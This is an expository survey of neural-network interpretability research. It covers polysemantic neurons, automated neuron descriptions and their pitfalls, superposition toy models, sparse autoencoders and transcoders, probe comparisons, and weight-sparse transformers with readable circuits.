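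Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure how many distinct patterns activate a unit. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each ResNet-50 unit and divided them into two to five groups. Their index is high if the groups are well separated, match different classes and are easy to name. Units in later layers scored higher. But Gupta and Kumar tested how well the groups separated against randomly rotated copies of the same data. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so the copies should form equally good groups and cannot serve as a baseline. Patches from later layers also cover more of the image, which may make them easier to name or match to a class.

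Automatic scores for learned directions raise similar doubts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the highest score for a neuron in the image model CLIP was 0.01, while units in a sparse dictionary scored up to 1.00. The score compares all pairs of images, weighted by how much they activate the unit. A neuron that is moderately active for most images will therefore score low even if its strongest responses are all to the same thing. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more uniform, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. But Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that standard interpretability measures for such dictionaries correlated neither with each other nor with a score the team had checked in a user study.

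Clear directions are not necessarily important to the network either. Colin and colleagues estimated that their directions influenced decisions about as much as the matching neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of a language model, recommends removing directions instead of units, because a direction includes all the redundant copies of a feature. Removing a direction may still have little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight learned features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time, and the predicted class never changed, even for the images that activated the feature most. The paper suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and positions in the image.

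In the late layers of ViT-B, an attention-based image classifier, the features most active for a class can even work against it, according to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026). The researchers also trained a dictionary on each unit's contribution to the output instead of its activity. Removing features from this dictionary damaged performance on the intended class more selectively than removing activity-based features.

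## Language model neurons described one at a time

Unlike an image classifier, a language model learns to predict text and has no list of classes for researchers to compare with each neuron. Researchers therefore often start from a neuron, look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common, and write a short description such as "legal clauses". If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, the description may cover only one of them.

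Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them in a stack of layers. The feed-forward part of each layer handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's representation by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through an activation function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. "Neuron" usually means one of the numbers between the two matrices. Some researchers also use the word for one coordinate of a layer's output, which has no activation function of its own, so there is less reason to expect it to be meaningful by itself.

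### Writing and scoring a description

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Have a person or another language model describe what these excerpts have in common.
3. Give the description to a "simulator", usually another language model, which predicts the neuron's activity on each token of some test excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

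In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the procedure by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. The descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

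Less than 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored well. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, while another count gives 1,700. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, but it can also result from a poor description or a poor simulator. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own ability to detect patterns.

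### The illusion in BERT

Two years before the GPT-2 project, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a serious problem with looking only at the strongest responses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google whose final layer can summarize a sentence in 768 numbers, and they called each of these numbers a neuron.

The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the dataset.

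To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or had strongly activated something.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

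The patterns were mostly real, since they were much rarer in random sets. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special role. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar representations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the representation space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset need not resemble those in another. Annotators probably imagined some of the patterns too, since some annotators reported patterns far more readily than others.

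Unusual sentences also filled many of the top-ten places. One Quora question about a rap lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

The neurons carried some information that held across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four datasets, but in more than three-quarters of those, the trend had the same direction every time. Unrelated directions would all agree only one time in eight. These weaker but more general trends were barely visible in the top ten sentences.

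The result may not apply equally to feed-forward neurons. In the image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied, single units were more closely tied to particular classes than random directions were. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one specific next token may not be subject to the illusion, because their role should not depend on the dataset. Its example texts for each neuron came from at least two sources, which supports the argument. However, the experiments covered only the neurons' strongest activations, so they could not show whether weaker activations had the same meaning.

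### Why the strongest examples can hide a meaning

A single large dataset does not solve the problem. Suppose a neuron responds to two topics, each of which occurs 100,000 times. For each topic, its activity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 5 for the first topic and 4 for the second. Each topic accounts for half of the responses. But the ten strongest responses will nearly all be above 8.7, and responses to the first topic exceed that level more than 80 times as often as responses to the second. All ten will come from the first topic about 90% of the time.

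If the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly all concern one topic, a researcher who sees only those excerpts would describe that topic correctly and have no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to a second. In practice, the second topic is discovered when the description fails on a new dataset or on excerpts that activate the neuron only moderately. Sampling excerpts from several levels of activity is therefore a better check than collecting more of the strongest ones.

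### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description, then checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fit the description.

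On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the description. Huang and colleagues call these figures "precision" and "recall", respectively, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron is active. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

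The original scoring method could easily miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five of those that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the description will get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

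A description can be true and still have low precision. Suppose a neuron responds to ten topics, each found in one excerpt in 1,000, and responds most strongly to the topic in its description. Its precision for that topic is 10%, so anyone using the neuron to detect the topic in ordinary text would get mostly false alarms. By the same calculation, there is a 96% chance that none of the five random excerpts contains any of the other nine topics, so the score usually won't reflect the neuron's responses to them.

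Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero as a response, which may make the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are. A higher threshold might have raised the precision, as it did for the "dog" unit in the model of reading, but it would also have missed more of the phrases that fit the descriptions.

The researchers also tried predicting the described concept from several neurons at once, scoring the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A linear readout from one neuron scored 0.60 with the neuron that best matched the description and 0.29 with a random neuron from the same layer. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. The descriptions helped in choosing a single neuron, but 16 random neurons did nearly as well as 16 with matching descriptions, as one would expect if information about each concept is spread widely over the layer.

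### Does the model use the neuron as described?

A description of what activates a neuron does not show what the neuron does. To test what neurons do, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then replaced the activity of selected neurons with the activity those neurons had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should now answer 2001.

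On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still much worse than choosing the neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant words. In the first layer, the best-correlated 20% of neurons, which still meant hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in the expected way on any task tested.

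This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that the descriptions were false. Other neurons may carry the same information and preserve the answer, as happened in some image classifiers.

Vague language makes the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Feldhus and Kopf describe newer tests in which a language model only decides whether a text would activate the neuron, or researchers change the neuron and check the effect on the output. These tests can reveal more errors, but only if the description is precise enough to be shown wrong.

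### Starting from a concept

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, from a concept to the neurons that represent it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the automated version of this search to a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, which fitted a linear readout for a concept and used its weights to identify the relevant neurons. These weights can mislead, because a neuron may have a large weight only because it helps cancel noise, as in the film study.

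In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which tries to detect a concept from at most *k* neurons. Increasing *k* shows how many neurons are needed. They found that one neuron was enough for some concepts, while others needed many.

Suppose a readout must detect the large red square among the eight pictures in the worked example, in a test where that picture appears half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally. With the condition code, one unit gives 100% accuracy. With the attribute code, the best readout reaches 79% with one unit, 93% with two and 100% with all three. Accuracy that starts high and stays flat as units are added therefore points to a selective unit, while accuracy that rises points to a concept spread over several units.

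As with other measures of selectivity, the result depends on which other texts are in the test. A neuron that responds to both French text and cooking recipes will look like a perfect French detector if the test contains no recipes. Even when one neuron detects a feature well, other neurons may carry the same information.

### A search always finds a best candidate

A search for "the neuron for X" ranks all the neurons, so one will come first even if no neuron represents X. That neuron may have ranked first by chance, as with the units chosen in the film study. Testing it on new texts would reveal a chance result, but would not rule out that the neuron responds to something that usually accompanies X, or to many other things as well as X.

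Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) show this problem in practice in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*. They took an existing method for finding neurons specific to one human language and applied it to programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The method looks for neurons that are active much more often for some languages than for others. It returned 1,260 to 2,752 neurons for each of five programming languages. They then removed each group and measured the percentage of programming problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

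| Neurons removed | Score for that language | Largest drop in another language |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 → 45.9 | Java, 49.4 → 46.5 |
| Java | 49.4 → 51.5 | C++, 47.6 → 45.0 |
| Python | 46.3 → 42.8 | JavaScript, 40.9 → 26.0 |
| Go | 34.8 → 33.9 | C++, 47.6 → 40.8 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 → 47.1 | Java, 49.4 → 44.4 |

In all five cases, performance fell more in another language than in the one whose neurons the researchers had removed. Removing the "Java" and "JavaScript" neurons improved the model's performance in those languages. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but the overall pattern does not support the labels. Yin and colleagues point out that programming languages share many constructs, such as loops, which makes it hard to separate their neurons by activity alone.

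One method for finding neurons specific to a programming language multiplies each neuron's activity by how strongly the model's error depends on that activity. A neuron counted as specific to a language only if its value for that language was at least 1.5 times its value for any other. Removing a language's neurons sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others. In Llama, the method found 4,656 neurons for Python but only 315 for Go, partly because Python produces stronger activity overall, so the counts do not show how much of the network each language uses.

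### Several descriptions for one neuron

One way to handle a neuron with several meanings is to describe each meaning separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of language model agents. One agent writes broad descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron most, and another splits those descriptions into single conditions. A clustering step groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. A final agent rewrites the description of each chosen condition for up to five rounds, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activity.

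Liu and colleagues applied the method to three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting step raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activity by about 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.517 to 0.619 in one layer of Gemma.

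The versions with and without rewriting both had several descriptions per neuron, so this gain shows the benefit of rewriting. The rewriting agent generated eight candidates per round and kept the best, so some of the gain would be due to chance if the same texts were used both to choose candidates and to compute the final score.

Liu and colleagues compare their multiple descriptions with single descriptions only through examples. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to certain US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often in connection with a university. Liu and colleagues replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes nearly everything in the other two, so the three are not unrelated meanings. The original description may well be more accurate than the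 third.

A meaning can also be lost between the first draft and the final descriptions. For another neuron, the first draft began with words about calculation, such as "Compute", but the six final descriptions all concern programming code and none mentions calculation. The clustering method can leave out conditions that do not fit a group, and it may have done so here. The number of descriptions is therefore only a rough guide to the number of meanings.

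### Splitting the neuron itself

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the neuron itself instead of its description. A neuron's activity before any activation function is a sum of contributions from units in the previous layer. If a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, different units should usually be responsible in each case. The method groups the neuron's strongest responses by these contributions and creates a subunit for each group. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their activities always add up to the original activity, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

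The researchers developed the method for image models but also tested it on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. A neuron here is again one coordinate of the feed-forward part's output. The table compares whole neurons with subunits, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Gemma, layer 16 | Gemma, layer 13 | Qwen, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts when the unit is active | 62.1 → 75.9 | 63.4 → 74.8 | 64.5 → 74.4 |
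| Description predicts how active it is | 1.5 → 8.3 | 2.0 → 8.1 | 0.0 → 4.9 |
| Judge finds the passage that does not belong | 20.3 → 20.8 | 20.5 → 21.6 | 21.6 → 22.6 |
| Text similarity separates active from inactive passages | 66.9 → 69.5 | 71.7 → 74.7 | 69.8 → 68.5 |

Descriptions of subunits were clearly better at predicting when a unit was active, but they still predicted the strength of its activity poorly. In the third test, a language model was given five passages, four of which activated the unit, and had to pick the one that didn't. Even for subunits, its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing, so it found almost nothing in common among the active passages.

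Weak activity seems to be the reason. The score on this test in layer 16 rose from 20.8 to 38.3 when only passages that reached at least 75% of a subunit's maximum counted as active. The score for predicting when a subunit was active rose from 75.9 to 85.5 when the cut was 25% of the maximum. The subunits were fairly consistent when strongly active but much less so otherwise. Some sparse dictionaries, which replace a layer's units with a larger set of learned features, scored higher than the subunits on most tests under the original cuts, but they reproduced the layer's activity less exactly.

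A single description of a Gemma neuron can leave out some of what the neuron responds to. Neuron 139 had the description "text describing software development and troubleshooting", but its sample passages included a line of web styling code and two pieces of conversation. The descriptions of its subunits mention font styles, the Middle East, biological processes, and dates in error logs. Neuron 543 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its single description scored 0.93 out of 1 at predicting when it was active, so a description can score highly even when the neuron has more than one meaning.

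Bağcı and colleagues split neurons 139 and 543 into 24 subunits each, but that number depends on the clustering settings and is not a count of each neuron's meanings. They chose settings that gave about 25 times as many units as the original layer, to match the size of the sparse dictionaries.

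## More features than units: superposition and sparse dictionaries

Splitting a neuron into subunits can separate its meanings, but it does not explain why the neuron has several. The most influential explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French". A layer with *m* units has only *m* perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn superposition when their features are rare enough.

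### Five features in two units

The toy model receives a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list *x* into *m* hidden units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Column *i* of the weight matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. The bias *b* shifts each output up or down by a fixed amount. Training reduces the loss

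*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

summed over features and inputs, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

Elhage and colleagues trained a version with five features and two hidden units. When all five features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Without the ReLU, such a network never represents more features than it has hidden units.

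The pentagon works because most of the overlap is harmless. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and the bias is 0. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, each feature's output before the ReLU is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of feature 1.

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
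| 1, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3, after the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted outputs are called interference. For feature 1, their squares before the ReLU add up to 1.5, so the total for all five features is 7.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest possible total for *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions as *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For five directions in a plane, this is also 7.5, so no other arrangement has less total interference. When one feature is present at a time, the ReLU removes the negative interference, which makes up 87% of the total.

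A negative bias can remove the rest. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a value of 1 for feature 1 produces an output of 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. But the same settings turn a value of 0.5 into 0.28. A strong bias therefore distorts weak features, and the trained networks used only a slight one.

Interference is more serious when two features occur together. In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 are present, but the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. This error is a small-scale example of the superposition catastrophe, which is rare only if the features are rare. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one, compared with 16% when each is absent half of the time.

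An even smaller case shows why rarity makes sharing worthwhile. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and must represent two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If it represents one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, its average squared error is *p*. If it represents them in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the output is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, and the average error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout of this unit can never explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so the ReLU is essential.

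How a network represents a feature also depends on the feature's importance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyzes a related model in which the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing helps in this model only if the features' values have a kurtosis above 3, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time.

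An observer who reads only one hidden unit of the pentagon cannot tell which feature is present. Suppose the direction of feature 1 lies along the axis of unit A. An activity of 0.31 in unit A could come from feature 1 at a value of 0.31, or from feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength. Reading unit B as well identifies the feature if only one is present. Rotating the pentagon does not help, because at most one of its five directions can lie along a unit's axis.

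The hidden units of this model have no activation function of their own, so nothing favors their axes over other directions. Elhage and colleagues found that both selective and polysemantic units can form in layers that do have one. They also found that models represent features that tend to occur together in perpendicular directions when there are enough dimensions, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. They suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

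### Shared units without superposition

Superposition makes some polysemantic units unavoidable, but such units can also appear in a layer with enough units to give every feature its own. For example, in the earlier pair of units with activities *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, the directions of the two features are perpendicular to each other but lie at 45° to the units' axes. In a language model's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, rotating the features away from the axes in this way does not impair the model, because the stream's coordinates have no activation function of their own.

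Noise during training can have a similar effect. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), methods such as dropout tend to make a network spread each feature redundantly over several units, so that each unit carries parts of several features. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of AlexNet units that matched a concept.

Units can also become shared by chance. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes a toy model with more units than features and a penalty on activity that pushes each feature towards a single unit. The unit that responds most to a feature at the start of training usually ends up representing it. With *m* units, the probability that two features start with the same most responsive unit is 1/*m*. With 100 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs should start with the same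 unit. If the two features push the unit in the same direction, they compete and at least one of them loses it. If they push it in opposite directions, which happens about half of the time, both can stay. Two or three units would therefore end up polysemantic, even though there are 900 more units than features. Experiments matched the predicted trend. A related workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise can replace the penalty.

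A reader of the original report objected that its training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so features could share a unit without ever causing an error. The reader predicted that the sharing would mostly disappear if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this needed testing.

The remedy for shared units depends on the cause. If the features are perpendicular, a rotation is enough to separate them. Superposition would in principle end once there were as many units as features. Chance sharing persists longer as units are added, because it becomes unlikely only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features.

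Chance probably isn't the main cause of polysemantic units in large language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that the same polysemantic patterns recur in models with different architectures and training. Random starting weights would pair different features in each model, but statistics shared by all large collections of text could produce the same pairings. The toy results on features that never occur together suggest this too. However, Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though well supported.

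### How a sparse dictionary works

In the toy model, researchers know the features and can look up their directions. In a trained language model they know neither, and a sparse dictionary is an attempt to estimate both from the activity of the units. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity *h* of a layer and computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ᵢₙ*h* + *b*ᵢₙ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ.

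The list *z* is usually several times as long as *h*. Each entry in *z* is meant to correspond to one feature, and the matching column of *W*ₒᵤₜ is the estimated direction of that feature. Training minimizes the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries at 0 for any one input. An ideal dictionary for the pentagon would have five entries, one for each corner, although it would be trained on the activity of only two units.

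Researchers usually fix the length of each column of *W*ₒᵤₜ at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the entries smaller and the columns longer. Even then, the penalty makes the entries too small. If a single feature is active with strength *a*, the loss is lowest when its entry is *a* − *λ*/2. Newer versions avoid this. A top-*k* autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

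A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the input to a feed-forward part of the model, *h*ᵢₙ, and predicts that part's output, *h*ₒᵤₜ:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ᵢₙ*h*ᵢₙ + *b*ᵢₙ)

*h*ₒᵤₜ ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ.

A sparse autoencoder redescribes the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so each of its entries has a condition that turns it on and an effect on the output. Transcoders are therefore better suited to tracing how one feature leads to another.

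Both methods compute all the entries in one pass, so they are fast enough for large models. Older methods searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input. The search has a theoretical advantage because the number of units it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of units that grows nearly as the square of the number of features present. The ReLU in a sparse autoencoder helps, but it is not guaranteed to close this gap in general.

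### What dictionaries found and what they miss

According to Barez and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) provided some of the first evidence that dictionary entries are easier to interpret than neurons, using small language models. By 2024, researchers including Templeton and colleagues had extended the method to models with billions of parameters. These dictionaries contained millions of entries, and changing some of them altered the models' behavior.

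The results made superposition more plausible but did not confirm it, since a dictionary can also find interpretable directions in a layer without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Similarly, random directions in the BERT experiments seemed as meaningful as neurons. A high score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

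Dictionaries also leave some activity unexplained. If a dictionary accounts for 90% of the variance in a layer's activity, its typical error is still about a third the size of the typical variation, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32. To see whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the layer's activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This check is still incomplete. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries with better reconstruction at the same sparsity do not reliably do better in practical tests.

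The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a small dictionary, one entry might respond to "bank" in both its financial and geographical senses. A larger dictionary may usefully split that entry into one for investment banks and another for river banks, but it may also split it into entries that respond to particular words regardless of their meaning. There is no obvious size at which the splitting should stop, so you can't tell from the number of entries how many features the network has.

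Absorption is a more serious problem when an entry is used as a detector. An entry for "starts with S" may respond to most such words but fail on "short", because a separate entry for "short" includes part of its direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have a strength of 1 when the word appears. A dictionary with one entry for each feature would activate both, for a penalty of 2*λ*. If the entry for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activity alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. This lowers the loss, but the "starts with S" entry no longer detects "short".

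*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a mathematical account of splitting and of hedging, in which a dictionary mixes features together. It traces both to features that often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 80% of inputs occur together in 64% of them. The paper also finds that both problems can arise in small dictionaries as well as large ones, so making a dictionary smaller does not reliably fix splitting.

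Two dictionaries trained on the same activity with different random starting values often share fewer than half their entries, although common and clear entries tend to reappear. If the true directions overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can produce the same activity, and we cannot tell from reconstruction alone which one the network uses. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a dictionary as one approximate description among several.

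### A comparison with simple probes

Even an imperfect dictionary would be useful if it helped with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes, decoders trained to detect a concept from a model's activity. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a tweet expressed happiness. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activity of Gemma-2-9B and linear probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

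Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help most when the training data were poor, so they also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs, such as inputs in another language. In most of these tests, they asked whether adding dictionary probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods and had to choose one method for each task before seeing the test results. They did this instead of comparing the best dictionary probe with the best ordinary one, which could have rewarded lucky results.

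With plenty of data, the dictionary probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve meaningfully with small or unbalanced training sets either. When labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs, an ordinary linear probe did better on average than a dictionary probe in a direct comparison. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used the layer of Gemma where ordinary probes worked best, which may have slightly favored those probes.

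The study's probes generally improved as the researchers gave them more dictionary entries, so information about a typical concept was spread over many entries, much as it had been over many neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite another study in which dictionary entries were worse than neurons at separating different facts about geography.

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that this was the wrong test, because a dictionary can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe requires someone to name the concept and collect labeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out other uses, and they list a few successes, including removing a bias from a classifier and finding undesirable features in a model that predicts human preferences. They also tried some exploratory uses, such as finding mislabeled data and misleading cues in a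 dataset. The dictionaries looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

By 2026 dictionaries and supervised methods had largely separate roles. Barez and colleagues recommend dictionaries for exploring what a model represents, and probes or other supervised methods for detecting a known concept. They also recommend testing any important dictionary entry by removing it and by activating it alone. Some groups now change the language model as well as the dictionary. One 2026 method trains the two together and pushes the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, so that each pattern of activity has only one description.

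### Training networks with few connections

Another way to avoid the problem is to train a network whose own units are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this by limiting the connections between units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few inputs and outputs cannot easily take part in many computations, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many units. The method also mildly limits activity, leaving about one unit in four active.

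The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activity. They call this set and its connections a circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

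In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had nine connections between 12 nodes, such as neurons and the channels that carry information between layers. One neuron was active for any opening quotation mark. Another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second to the end of the string. Both neurons can be read alone within this task, but only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the code in the training data.

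A second circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors followed the activity of the channel that carried the average. This is stronger evidence than a circuit's small size, because the researchers predicted the failure on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

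Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to 0 makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

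To apply the method to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing one and learned translations between the activities of the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

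### Whether the circuits are faithful

A 2026 replication, which used simple English sentences instead of Python, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also found that the search can produce circuits that the complete model does not use. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit by choosing which units to silence.

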